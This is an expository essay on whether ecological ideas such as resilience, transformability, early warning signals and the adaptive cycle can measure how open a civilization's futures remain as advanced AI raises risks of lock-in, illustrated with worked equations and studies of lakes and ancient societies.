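# Resilience, adaptive capacity and evolvability as models of how open a civilization's future remains

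## What it means to keep a civilization's futures open, and why ecology is consulted

Optionality is the range of substantially different long-run futures that a civilization can still reach by its own choice. The idea has drawn attention because some writers expect advanced artificial intelligence to settle questions of power and values for a very long time. The tools for studying it are older and come mostly from biology. Ecologists have asked since the 1970s why some lakes, reefs and forests absorb a shock while others collapse, and evolutionary biologists study how living things keep the ability to produce useful change. It is unclear whether their answers apply to economies and governments, which matters because people already use those answers to give advice about AI.

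Two imaginary societies, Arden and Brack, have the same income per head, and both use AI to run most of their offices, factories and police work. In Arden, voters can remove the government, and the law on AI lapses every twenty years unless parliament renews it. Several firms sell AI systems, and enough people still know how to run a hospital or a tax office that the country could remove a system that turned out badly. In Brack, one ruling group controls the AI that directs the police and the army, a single system sets prices and hands out credit, and nobody outside the group can change any of this. National income statistics would not show the difference between them, but Arden can still change its form of government, its economy and its use of AI. Brack can't, although it might well last longer.

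Under this definition, futures have to differ in ways that matter, so fifty brands of the same phone do not widen Arden's range of futures. A plague that toppled Brack's rulers would not count as an option, because nobody in Brack chose it. Options do not have to be good, so Arden's include wrecking its economy or voting itself into Brack's position. People value optionality mainly because they do not know which future is best and expect to learn more.

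### Why advanced AI raises the question

Brack is in lock-in, where some feature of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill gives several reasons to think AI could make lock-in easier. Rulers have needed people to work and fight for them, which gives people some bargaining power. Once machines do both jobs, people lose that power, and MacAskill thinks even a democracy could well turn autocratic. AI could also enforce a commitment indefinitely. Finally, the sun puts out about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a country or company with a brief technological lead could make it permanent by seizing the solar system's resources first.

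Several of MacAskill's remedies are forms of delay. He wants major new laws and institutions to carry an expiry date, an idea he traces to Thomas Jefferson, who held that every constitution and every law should lapse after 19 years. Similarly, the governments that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, signed interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary form helped to bring in countries other than the United States. MacAskill warns that he has not vetted his proposals deeply and that some may do harm. The essay also shows a conflict, because a single country or project with a long lead would have room to slow AI development, giving everyone more time, but would also concentrate power in the kind of place where lock-in could start.

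In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill named the broader aim viatopia. A viatopia is a society that has not reached one of the best possible futures, and may not yet know what such a future would look like, but is well placed to get there. MacAskill contrasts this aim with utopianism, which fixes on an end-state that later generations may find abhorrent, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. He compares it to the position of a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but can still see that a good education keeps careers open. The provisional list of conditions on Forethought's site includes both preserving optionality and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. These two conditions are in tension. Arden's elections keep its futures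 open only as long as no temporary majority can abolish elections, so a viatopia seems to need to hold some things fixed to keep others open.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), focus on a narrower worry, about regulation. According to its announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2026) aims to preserve democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings a transition at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock argue that a government can lose its options by acting too early or too late. Early rules tend to stick even when they miss their target. For example, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Late rules are poorly prepared, because a state needs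 years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers.

Winter and Bullock advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well, advice that Bullock (2026) restated in July. The "radical" part is that they would have governments spend almost without limit on that capacity, even on a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money. They do weigh the harm to innovation. They also accept that preparation could stop being enough if transformative AI were imminent and dire risks were appearing. However, their proposal concerns the options of democratic governments, which are narrower than those of a civilization. Broad legal powers over AI that give a good government more choices also give those choices to whoever captures that government next.

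Nobody can count the futures that a society could reach, so anyone who wants to know whether the range is shrinking has to use a measurable proxy. Ecology is consulted as a possible source of such proxies.

### The ecological recipe

In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling redefined resilience as the amount of disturbance a system can take before it shifts to another way of working. This left open which features to protect. The ecologist Simon Levin offered an answer in *Fragile Dominion* (1999), which closes with eight "commandments" of environmental management. In a review titled *The Biosphere as Complex Adaptive System*, Case (2001) identifies three as the core: keep a system heterogeneous, modular and redundant. The other five are to reduce uncertainty, expect surprise, tighten feedback so that people feel the results of what they do, build trust and follow the golden rule.

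The nitrogen cycle illustrates this reasoning. All higher life depends on bacteria that turn nitrogen gas into usable compounds, and on other bacteria that carry out the remaining steps. Many species take part in each step, and each species contains many genetic variants, so only a very large catastrophe could stop the cycle. Case bases the general claim on computer models of complex adaptive systems, whose overall behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. *Resilience, Robustness, and Marine Ecosystem-based Management* (Levin and Lubchenco, 2008) cites field experiments on rocky shores in Panama, where removing a single group of consumers, the animals that graze or hunt there, made little visible difference because other groups took over its work. The shore changed catastrophically only when the experimenters removed every group.

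Two papers turned this thinking into general advice in 2012. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow et al., 2012) separates resilience to a known hazard from "general resilience", which has to work against shocks nobody foresaw. Its example is the Japanese tsunami of 2011. The seawalls could hold back a wave of 5.7 metres, the highest planners expected, but the wave was 14 metres high. It shut down backup generators that the designers of nuclear power stations had placed on the assumption that the walls would hold. *Toward Principles for Enhancing the Resilience of Ecosystem Services* (Biggs, Schlüter et al., 2012) covers ways to protect the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as crops and clean water. It draws seven principles from the literature, a workshop run as a mock court and a survey of leading experts.

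Other fields have taken a three-part recipe from this work: diversity, redundancy and modularity. Diversity is how many kinds of component a system has, how evenly the components are divided among those kinds, and how much the kinds differ. A couple who live on a farm income and a nurse's salary, for example, will not lose both to one bad harvest. Redundancy is having more components or capacity for a function than normal conditions require, such as a spare key at a neighbour's house. Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that have dense links within them and weak links between them. In a house with separate electrical circuits, a fault in the kitchen leaves the bedroom lights on.

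Redundancy and diversity overlap, but they can also conflict. A spare key is useful because it matches the original, but for the same reason both keys stop working if someone changes the lock. Biggs and colleagues describe redundancy as close to the opposite of disparity, their word for how different the components are.

The literature behind diversity, redundancy and modularity also groups the conditions differently and includes more of them. Carpenter and colleagues list nine: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness (small units of governance inside larger ones), monitoring, leadership and trust. They don't list redundancy by name, though parts of it appear under diversity and reserves. Biggs and colleagues pair redundancy with diversity and treat modularity as one aspect of managing connectivity. Their other principles include learning, broad participation and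 governance by several overlapping authorities. Keeping only diversity, redundancy and modularity leaves out most of the conditions that concern how people notice a problem, argue about it and decide. That omission is a problem for optionality, because the futures have to be ones that a civilization can choose.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply the ecological argument to AI. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One requirement for humanity to have control is "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Civilization, they argue, has always drawn that capacity from the plurality of its peoples, institutions and ways of doing things. Because these fail for unrelated reasons, no single shock destroys them all. They compare this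 to the insurance that keeps a diverse ecosystem stable, where some species make up for another's bad year.

Chin and colleagues think AI is weakening this insurance. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the market for business access to large language models through programming interfaces. If those models learn from overlapping data and share a similar design, they may also share blind spots. Instead of many human decision-makers making different mistakes, the same mistake could then occur everywhere, much as one blight can ruin a country that plants one crop. Chin and colleagues propose a remedy based on bank regulation. After the 2008 crisis, regulators began to sort the most important banks into five classes, with larger capital buffers for the higher ones, and they keep the top class empty to discourage further growth. Governments could similarly impose duties on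 AI companies that increase with their systemic importance, and could help new companies enter the market.

This argument about shared failure is plausible, though the evidence specific to AI is thin. Market share shows how many firms sell models, but not how differently those models fail. Chin and colleagues cite a run of failures on Amazon's storefront in March 2026, after the company made its own coding agent mandatory for most engineers, but the cause is contested. Internal documents pointed to AI-assisted changes, while Amazon publicly disputed that its tools were at fault. Chin and colleagues go further and warn that an extreme loss of control could be irreversible and could close off the "option space" in which humanity might realise its ideals. That claim is about optionality, and the evidence from crops, banks and outages bears on it only indirectly, because it concerns whether a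 system keeps running.

### From a measurement to an open future

The recipe depends on two inferences. The first is that a measured property, such as the number of independent AI suppliers, predicts a capacity, such as the ability to keep hospitals open when one supplier fails. The second is that this capacity keeps futures open, for instance by letting a government ban or replace an AI system without paralysing the country. Either inference can be wrong. If five suppliers rent the same data centre, a power failure there could stop them all, so counting them would overstate the hospitals' protection. And even if a country can replace any AI system, its futures may still narrow if the people who decide on replacements never change.

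So a proxy for optionality has to pass three tests:

1. Someone can measure it.
2. It predicts performance under shocks that nobody used to build it.
3. It tracks the futures that a society can reach, and not only the survival of the present order.

These properties are harder to measure than the examples of spare keys and kitchen circuits suggest. Case notes that no one claims to know how diverse even the nitrogen bacteria are. Biggs and colleagues wrote that their field still needed practical methods for measuring diversity and redundancy. They find connectivity harder still, since a researcher might count flows of energy, resources or information, or the movements of species, and the links may vary over time. Even a good measurement would be hard to interpret by itself. Levin and Lubchenco expect robustness to peak at some intermediate level of each property. Biggs and colleagues draw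 a hump-shaped curve for diversity and redundancy, with brittleness at the low end and stagnation at the high end, but add that its exact form is unknown. Without knowing the curve, someone who finds that diversity is rising cannot tell whether the system is becoming safer or more stagnant.

Testing a measure on new shocks guards against hindsight. After any disaster it is easy to find a feature the survivors shared, and a measure built from that feature will fit that disaster very well. A fairer test would be to score a set of regions or countries, leave the scores unchanged, wait for a drought, bank run or cyberattack of a kind the scorers did not have in mind, and then check whether the places with high scores did better. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that only a few case studies had so far shown how well strategies for general resilience work in the long run.

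Brack is the hard case for the requirement about reachable futures. Its rulers could keep two rival security services, a stock of spare data centres, and a system of internal permits that stops a revolt in one province from spreading to the next. Brack would then meet the checklist's three criteria of diversity, redundancy and modularity, but its futures would be as closed as before. Ecologists are familiar with this problem. Levin and Lubchenco insist on asking what is robust, and point out that influenza persists despite medical efforts because new strains continually replace old ones. Biggs and colleagues describe the Amudarya basin in Central Asia, where vested interests, patronage and reinforcing feedbacks in agriculture sustain a way of managing water that cannot meet the region's needs.

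Evidence on this last requirement will probably always be indirect, because we can observe only one of a society's possible histories. The closest substitute is evidence of smaller reversals, such as whether a government that loses an election leaves office, whether a legislature has repealed a law that powerful people liked, or whether a public agency has ever dropped an AI supplier and carried on working. Unlike Brack, Arden could produce such a record. But even a good record covers only the past, and if MacAskill is right about bargaining power, AI may remove some of the conditions that made earlier reversals possible.

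## Resilience: how a system stays in one regime or tips into another

Resilience is the oldest ecological measure that might serve as a proxy for optionality, and ecologists connected the two from the start. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, advised managers who care about resilience to keep their options open. The ecologist Brian Walker, in CSIRO Publishing's *A lesson in ‘resilience’*, later described resilience itself as being "about keeping options open". Resilience keeps options open only in some systems, and a small equation shows why.

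### From constancy to persistence

Before Holling, ecologists mostly assumed that a population has one normal level, and studied how far it swings around that level and how quickly it returns. Holling did the same until he combined realistic equations for how predators feed with equations for how prey breed. He recalled in *A Journey of Discovery* (2006) that, to his surprise, the combination had two stable levels. This happened because, when prey are scarce, predators have not yet learned to find them and the prey struggle to find mates.

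One of Holling's field cases was the Lake Michigan trout fishery, where crews caught around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches rose for the next four years, and then the population collapsed, almost to nothing by the 1950s. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, though lampreys were still very rare at the time. Holling argued that decades of heavy fishing had left the trout unable to absorb even a few extra deaths, so a change in the climate or a new competitor would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not.

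In other cases the old state did not come back when the pressure eased. Whitefish in Lake Huron and herring in Lake Erie stayed scarce after fishing declined. On dry grazing land in the western United States, mesquite and other woody plants replaced grass. A 17-year experiment there showed that once these plants were big and dense enough to take most of the water, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back.

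Holling drew a different lesson from the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees in eastern Canada. It stays very rare for decades, then breaks out and destroys most of the mature fir. There had been six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Each one gives spruce and birch a chance against the fir that would otherwise crowd them out, and young fir grows up to feed the next outbreak. Populations swing wildly, yet the forest persists, and Holling thought the swings were the reason. Thirty years of records on Canadian forest insects showed a similar pattern. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated more than those in mild climates but coped better with extreme weather, so a steady population or catch is poor evidence of safety.

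Holling separated two properties that ecologists had been treating as one, and he gave them the names still in use in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its usual state after a small disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can take before it shifts to another regime. The budworm forest has little engineering resilience but a great deal of ecological resilience.

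Holling later admitted that his early field evidence for sudden shifts had been "only suggestive", and the biologist Van Savage, in *Resilience Redounding*, reads Holling's 1973 paper as a call to arms that draws few true conclusions. In 1985 Wayne Sousa and Joseph Connell searched published population records for signs of more than one stable state and found none, which by Holling's account led population ecologists to abandon the idea. Holling replied that the records were too short. The budworm series covered 45 years, about one boom and bust, but a proper test would need yearly counts over several generations of trees, perhaps 150 years. He thought later work on lakes, coral reefs and mammals had supplied the missing evidence.

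Holling's reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to apply to civilizations. If the slow variable is a constitution or a religion rather than a tree, the record would have to cover several constitutions or religions.

### Basins, thresholds and a worked example

A basin of attraction is all the conditions from which a system, left alone, moves towards the same regime. The usual picture is a ball in a landscape of valleys, where each valley is a basin and the ridge between two valleys is a threshold. One of the simplest equations with two valleys is

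dx/dt = h + x − x³

Let x be how murky a lake is, with negative numbers meaning clear water, and let h be the push towards murkiness from fertiliser washing off nearby farms. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes.

With h at 0, the right-hand side is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so an undisturbed lake can stay at any of these points. At −0.5 the right-hand side is −0.375, so the lake drifts down towards −1. At 0.5 it is +0.375, so the lake drifts up towards 1. The stable states are therefore −1 (clear) and 1 (murky), and 0 is the threshold between them. If a storm stirs the lake up from −1 to −0.1, the lake clears again, but if the storm moves it to 0.1, it becomes permanently murky.

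A small deviation y from a stable state x changes at a speed of about (1 − 3x²)y. At x = −1 this is −2y, so the deviation shrinks at a rate of 2. This recovery rate is the clear lake's engineering resilience. Its ecological resilience is its distance to the threshold, which is 1.

If farmers use more fertiliser and h rises to 0.3, the clear state moves to about −0.79 and its threshold to about −0.34, so the distance between them shrinks to 0.45. The recovery rate falls to about 0.86. The water looks only a little worse, but a storm of size 0.5, from which the lake would previously have recovered, now tips it out of the clear state.

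When h reaches about 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), the clear state and the threshold meet at −0.58. Above that value of h, the clear state no longer exists, and the lake slides to a murky state near 1.15 even without a storm. If h then returns to 0.3, the clear state exists again, but the lake is in the other basin and, short of a large shock, stays there until h drops below −0.385. Ecologists call this dependence on the past hysteresis, and it would explain why the whitefish and the grass did not return.

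In this example both kinds of resilience decline together, but one can change without the other. If everything in the lake happened ten times faster, the recovery rate at h = 0 would be 20, but the threshold would still be 1 away. For the same reason, a country that recovers quickly from small recessions may be no further from collapse than one that recovers slowly.

Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, divide ecological resilience more finely:

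- Latitude is the most a system can change before it loses its ability to recover. For the clear lake at h = 0, that is the distance from −1 to 0.
- Precariousness is how close the system currently is to the threshold. A lake that a storm has just pushed to −0.1 is precarious, however wide its basin.
- Resistance is how hard the system is to move, which corresponds to the depth of the valley. Adding up the opposing push all the way from the clear state to the threshold gives 0.25 at h = 0, but only about 0.025 at h = 0.3.

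Walker and colleagues add a fourth aspect, the influence of larger and smaller systems, which belongs with the adaptive cycle. Human body temperature shows why these aspects need separate names. Our best working temperature is very close to a lethal one, so the body is always precarious, but evolution has given it such strong temperature control that it rarely crosses that threshold. Fisheries and farms have no such evolutionary history, and Walker and colleagues think this makes them much more likely to cross their thresholds. They also warn that a landscape of valleys does not fit every system, especially where people and nature interact at several scales. They recommend rough qualitative judgements of all the aspects together, because the aspects can be measured accurately in few systems.

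### Why a system slows down before it tips

Nobody has the equation for a real society, but critical slowing down offers a method that needs only a record of the society's behaviour. If a deviation shrinks at rate λ, the fraction that remains after a time step Δt is exp(−λΔt). With a time step of 1, 14% of a deviation remains in the clear lake when h is 0, and 43% when h is 0.3.

Real lakes constantly receive small random knocks. Each observed deviation is what remains of the previous one plus a fresh knock. If the knocks are independent, the correlation between one observation and the next (the lag-one autocorrelation) is exactly exp(−λΔt). It therefore rises from 0.14 to 0.43 as h goes from 0 to 0.3. The variance is proportional to 1/λ, so it also rises by a factor of about 2.3. At the point where the clear state disappears, λ reaches zero and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

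| Push h | Lower state | Threshold | Distance between them | Depth of basin | Recovery rate | Lag-one autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.34 | 1.46 | 0.62 | 2.80 | 0.06 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approaches 1 |

The derivation also shows when the method should fail. The method assumes that the knocks are small and that the basin shrinks slowly. A single storm of size 1.1 would tip the lake at h = 0 without warning. If the weather became more persistent from year to year, the autocorrelation would rise even if the lake's basin had not changed.

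### How well the warning signs work

The method should work best in lakes. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which Stephen Carpenter's team gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the shift, as the theory predicts. But the experimenters were causing the change, so they already knew which kind was coming.

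O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, ran a harder test on long plankton records from nine lakes. They counted plant plankton and animal plankton in each lake as separate cases, then checked which cases had a sudden change that resembled the tipping in the equation above, with a small extra push causing a large shift and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the eighteen cases qualified. This gave 44 time series from before such a shift and 242 that did not lead to one. They then chose the data cleaning most favorable to the warning signs.

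Most of the indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which pooled several kinds of plankton and added new data step by step, classified series correctly with a probability of 0.59 on monthly data and 0.71 on yearly data, and both uncertainty ranges included 0.5. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92% of the approaching shifts in the monthly data but correctly identified only 20% of the series with no approaching shift. Another version correctly identified 77% of those series but recognised only 12% of the shifts.

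Two studies of ancient societies look more encouraging. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used timber from archaeological sites in the American Southwest. Tree rings date felling to the year, providing an annual record of building activity from about 500 to 1300. They reasoned that unrest and lost confidence disturb building, so the autocorrelation of tree-felling should rise if a society recovers more slowly from each bad harvest. They measured this autocorrelation in moving windows, usually 60 years long, before each of five transformations in which people abandoned old settlements, rituals and styles.

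Autocorrelation rose before four of the five transformations. Scheffer and colleagues compared the results with 1,000 randomised versions of each series and estimated the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 0.0038. Drought alone does not explain the timing, because some earlier and worse harvests had not led to any transformation. However, the signal gave no warning of the most dramatic transformation, in the late 1200s, when the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. Scheffer and colleagues attribute that departure to outside causes, including a severe turn in the climate, though they concede that the series may be too short and noisy to show a signal.

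*European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates that archaeologists had recovered for each period between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. In seven of nine regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse. Simulations suggested that dating errors and uneven sampling were unlikely to have produced the pattern.

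Four out of five and seven out of nine are good hit rates, but neither study gives a false-alarm rate. Both looked at periods that ended in a collapse or transformation, and Scheffer and colleagues picked the dates of collapse by eye. We would also need to know how often the same signs appear in societies that carry on as before. The lake results show why this matters, since the model that caught nearly every shift did so by giving warnings almost everywhere.

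*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two Pueblo areas that both changed profoundly. At Mesa Verde the change came with factions, social breakdown and violence. At Zuni it was largely peaceful, and people replaced restricted ritual buildings with ones open to more of the community. Settlement sizes became more variable before both changes, although much more so at Mesa Verde. This kind of warning sign can therefore precede either a breakdown or a fairly orderly reform, and which of the two follows matters most for a civilization's options.

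### Resilient tyrannies

The same equation can describe politics. Let −1 be a closed order like Brack's and 1 an open one like Arden's, and start with h at 0, where both are stable. If Brack's rulers then use AI to make their police more effective, h falls to −0.3. The closed order now recovers from small protests faster, at a rate of 2.80 instead of 2, and the distance to its threshold grows from 1 to 1.46 (first row of the table). An uprising of size 1.2, which would have toppled it before, now fails.

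If h falls below −0.385, the open order is no longer stable, and the society returns to closed rule after an uprising of any size. The closed regime is now more resilient by every measure in the table, but the society can settle in only one regime instead of two. Because resilience describes a single regime and optionality depends on how many regimes people can reach, a deeper basin can leave a society with fewer futures open to it.

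A fragile regime doesn't necessarily keep futures open, because a drought or a coup that hardly anyone chose may tip a society that is close to a threshold. Counting basins isn't enough to measure openness either, since a second regime may exist in principle without anyone having the means to reach it.

Walker and colleagues write that resilience is "not always a good thing", and that people in an undesirable basin may need to reduce its resilience before they can leave. A "rigidity trap" is a system in which tight control and heavy past investment preserve an arrangement that no longer serves people well. The Amudarya basin's entrenched water management fits that description.

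Scheffer and colleagues suggest how such a trap works in a society. An elite that benefits from the existing order spends its wealth on protecting it. People hesitate to abandon buildings, beliefs and rituals in which they have invested a lot, even when leaving would be better. They also tend to share the opinions of those around them. In the team's simple model of public opinion, this conformity is enough to create a threshold. As problems get worse, attitudes hardly move for a long time, and then most people turn against the old order almost at once. Scheffer and colleagues think the Pueblo transformations were probably overdue when they came. If so, the loss of resilience before each one may have been partly beneficial.

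Walker's remark about keeping options open does hold for a regime that lets people choose. If Arden's electoral system is resilient enough to survive a financial crisis, its voters keep the power to change course. Avoiding a shift that is hard to reverse also protects options, as with the lake. But before a regime's resilience can count as evidence of open futures, somebody has to judge whether the regime allows choice, because recovery rates and autocorrelation don't measure that.

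### Transformability

Resilience theorists answer the problem of the stable tyranny by arguing that resilience was never meant to cover everything. Walker and colleagues add two other capacities, adaptability and transformability. Adaptability is the capacity of the people in a system to manage its resilience, which in the equation means changing x or h. If a lake is murky, they might lock up the phosphorus with chemicals, which moves the lake back into the clear basin, or change how they farm, which makes the clear basin larger. Transformability is the ability to build a different kind of system once ecological, economic or social conditions have made the present one untenable. Describing the new system requires a different equation with different variables.

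The main example comes from southeastern Zimbabwe. After decades of cattle ranching, the land had become worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s prompted ranchers to remove their cattle and fences and merge many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, which earned money from tourism and hunting. A model that tracked only grass, shrubs and cattle could not have represented this future.

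Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Resilience thinking* (reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*), add that transformation on a small scale can support resilience on a larger one. This partly eases the conflict. A country might keep its constitution longer if its towns and provinces can replace failing industries or school systems without first bringing down the national order.

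The answer works as a matter of definition. Brack has high resilience and low transformability, and nobody who uses both terms needs to call it a success. But the definition in Walker and colleagues covers only systems that have become untenable, which is too narrow for optionality. Brack's order may be tenable, and a civilization with open futures could also leave a tolerable regime for a better one. The definition also doesn't specify who does the transforming, so a faction that turned Arden into Brack would have shown high transformability.

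Walker and colleagues did not try to measure transformability, the capacity to replace a system with a new one, and said they were speculating about what it depends on. They suggested factors such as a wide range of skills and occupations, trust, variety in institutions, and good communication between levels of society. They expected some overlap with the sources of adaptability, but also a tension between protecting a system that people like and preparing to replace it.

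*The human experience of social transformation* draws on archaeological data about past transformations in the American Southwest, northern Mexico and the North Atlantic. It counts a change as a transformation if it was major and lasting and would have made people's lives substantially different. These data record outcomes, which are a poor guide to a society's capacity to transform. A society may transform because it has no alternative, or stay as it is because its people are content. The Four Corners emigration and the peaceful reforms at Zuni could both count as transformations, though they suggest very different degrees of control.

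A real measure would require scoring societies on something like Walker's list in advance, then comparing how those under similar pressure fared when they tried to change. In a more modest project in the Northern Highlands of Wisconsin, local people and scientists worked out four futures for their lake district, ranging from a theme-park economy to a smaller population reorganised around tribal initiatives. Local media covered the scenarios widely, and residents argued about whether they could or should steer the region towards any of them. The project made it easier to think about large changes, but it did not test whether the region could make them.

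## The adaptive cycle and panarchy: how growth, rigidity and collapse are linked

A landscape of basins shows where a system will settle, but not why a basin shrinks or what follows a collapse. Holling proposed the adaptive cycle in 1986 to explain both. In this model, a system becomes more efficient and more rigid as it matures, until a shock breaks it up and its parts can form something new. If societies work this way, the range of futures open to them should narrow as they mature and widen after a collapse.

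### A forest that burns and regrows

The cycle has four phases, which are easiest to see in a conifer forest that burns every century or two:

- Growth: grasses, shrubs and birch spread quickly over the burnt ground, where there is plenty of light and little competition.
- Conservation: over the following decades conifers overtop everything else and take most of the light, water and nutrients. Dead wood piles up and the crowns of the trees touch.
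- Release: lightning starts a fire that would have gone out in a younger forest. Here it spreads from crown to crown, and nutrients that took a century to accumulate turn to ash within days.
- Reorganization: buried seeds, surviving roots and newcomers compete for the open soil. Small accidents, such as which seeds blow in first, can decide what grows there next.

Growth and conservation form the slow "front loop" of the adaptive cycle, and release and reorganization form the fast "back loop". A forest that grows back after release, for example, may resemble the one it replaced or belong to a different regime.

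Three quantities are supposed to trace this path: potential, connectedness and ecological resilience. Potential is the capital a system has built up, such as the carbon and nutrients in a forest or the skills in an economy. Connectedness is the number and strength of the links between the system's parts. In the usual account, potential and connectedness rise through growth and conservation while resilience falls, and release reverses all three trends.

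Ecologists disagree, however, about how resilience changes during the cycle. In the summary of the theory given in *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems* (Abel, Cumming and Anderies, 2006), resilience grows through the conservation phase and collapses only at release. *Panarchy* (Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues, 2020), a review of the theory's first two decades, describes two traps where the cycle can stall. Potential, connectedness and resilience are all low in a poverty trap and all high in a rigidity trap. One example of a rigidity trap is a river plain that relies on expensive levees for flood control the land once provided naturally.

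A society on the verge of collapse and one that could last for centuries might therefore both have high potential and high connectedness. Only resilience would distinguish them, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

### Cycles inside larger cycles

Holling and the ecologist Lance Gunderson extended the idea in their 2002 book *Panarchy*. A panarchy is a set of adaptive cycles in which small, fast cycles are nested inside large, slow ones. A tree lives and dies within a stand of trees, and the stand burns and regrows within a forest. Similarly, a firm may fail while its industry grows.

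Two kinds of link connect the levels. In "revolt", a collapse at a small scale spreads upward. One burning tree can set a whole forest on fire if most stands are old and dry at the same time, but not if young stands lie between them. In "remember", a larger and slower system supplies what a smaller one needs to recover, as when seeds and animals from the surrounding forest move into a burnt patch. A town that loses its main employer may similarly draw on national unemployment insurance, courts and universities.

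Panarchy extends the picture of a single basin by linking a system's parts. Whether a local failure spreads to the whole system depends on the condition of the other parts, and what replaces the failed part depends on what survives at the levels above it.

### An attempt to compute the cycle

*Computing the adaptive cycle* (zu Castell and Schrenk, 2020) presents a method for placing a real system on the cycle using only a time series for each of its components, such as a country's yearly exports or the area a plant species covers.

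The method first measures how much information passes between each pair of components. If last year's rail freight helps to predict this year's exports better than last year's exports do alone, information flows from freight to exports. The size of the flow from J to I is the transfer entropy:

T(J→I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ, jₙ) · log [ p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ, jₙ) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ) ]

Here iₙ and jₙ are the states of I and J at time n. The fraction compares the probability of I's next state given both histories with its probability given I's history alone. Flows that pass a significance test become the links of a network.

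Let T be the sum of all the flows, out(J) everything that leaves J and in(I) everything that reaches I. Then

Potential = −Σ T(J→I) · log [ T(J→I) / T ]

Connectedness = Σ T(J→I) · log [ T(J→I) · T / (out(J) · in(I)) ]

Potential is high when a lot of flow is spread over many links. Connectedness is high when you can tell where a flow ends from where it starts. To measure resilience, zu Castell and Schrenk turn the network into two matrices, called graph Laplacians, and take the smallest non-zero absolute value among the real parts of their eigenvalues. This number is meant to measure roughly how hard it is to break the network apart. They also divide it by the strength of the strongest flow.

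A system with three components shows how the formulas behave, with logarithms to base 2:

| Network | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ring of three links, 1 bit each | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1.5 |
| All six possible links, 0.5 bits each | 7.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| The same ring, 0.5 bits each | 2.38 | 2.38 | 3 |

The last row has the same pattern of links as the first, but its flows are half as strong. That change alone halves potential and connectedness and doubles resilience, which is what a release is supposed to look like. Part of the expected opposition between connectedness and resilience is therefore built into the formulas, so finding it in data is weaker evidence for the cycle than it seems.

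Zu Castell and Schrenk tried the method on three kinds of system. The first was a computer simulation of 24 interacting genotypes over 5,000 time steps, in which connectedness peaked when resilience dropped, and vice versa. The second comprised the economies of Germany, Greece and Italy from 2004 to 2015, described by 19 economic variables. Germany appeared to go through a complete cycle after the financial crisis, with a release in 2010–11, renewed growth until 2013 and then a second breakdown.

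Greece had a similar curve, including a growth phase that began in 2011, when investors were losing trust in its economy and its borrowing costs were rising steeply. Zu Castell and Schrenk attribute the mismatch to European aid. They may be right, but they also treat agreement with borrowing costs in Germany and Italy as support for the method, so it is unclear what result would have counted against it.

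The third system was a plot of 39 plant species in Kansas that experimenters burned in the spring of 2008, 2011 and 2014. Most surprisingly, the system broke down in 2013, a year before the last fire. Zu Castell and Schrenk attribute this to drought. Resilience did not recover afterwards, although the theory predicts that it should. Their cases also did not support the idea that the back loop is generally faster than the front loop. The European and Kansas series had only 12 and 14 yearly values, and the method filled in extra points between them, so these curves are based on very little data.

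*Modeling social resilience* (2023) defines potential differently, as the number of alternative states a system could be in. This definition is closer to optionality than a stock of capital is, although it includes states that nobody could choose. The paper also reports finding the adaptive cycle in data about real organisations.

### What the audits found

Few researchers have tried to test the cycle in this way. A decade after the book appeared, references to panarchy were rising steadily, but most were descriptive or abstract. Rocha and colleagues later used software to sort 2,177 documents by topic, and coded 42 papers by hand. The adaptive cycle was the most popular idea, appearing in 81% of the coded papers. About half of the papers were conceptual or used panarchy only as a metaphor. Of the 22 empirical cases, 77% relied on qualitative methods, and they generally examined histories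 whose outcomes were already known. Researchers still had no reliable way to tell which phase a system was in or how likely it was to enter the next.

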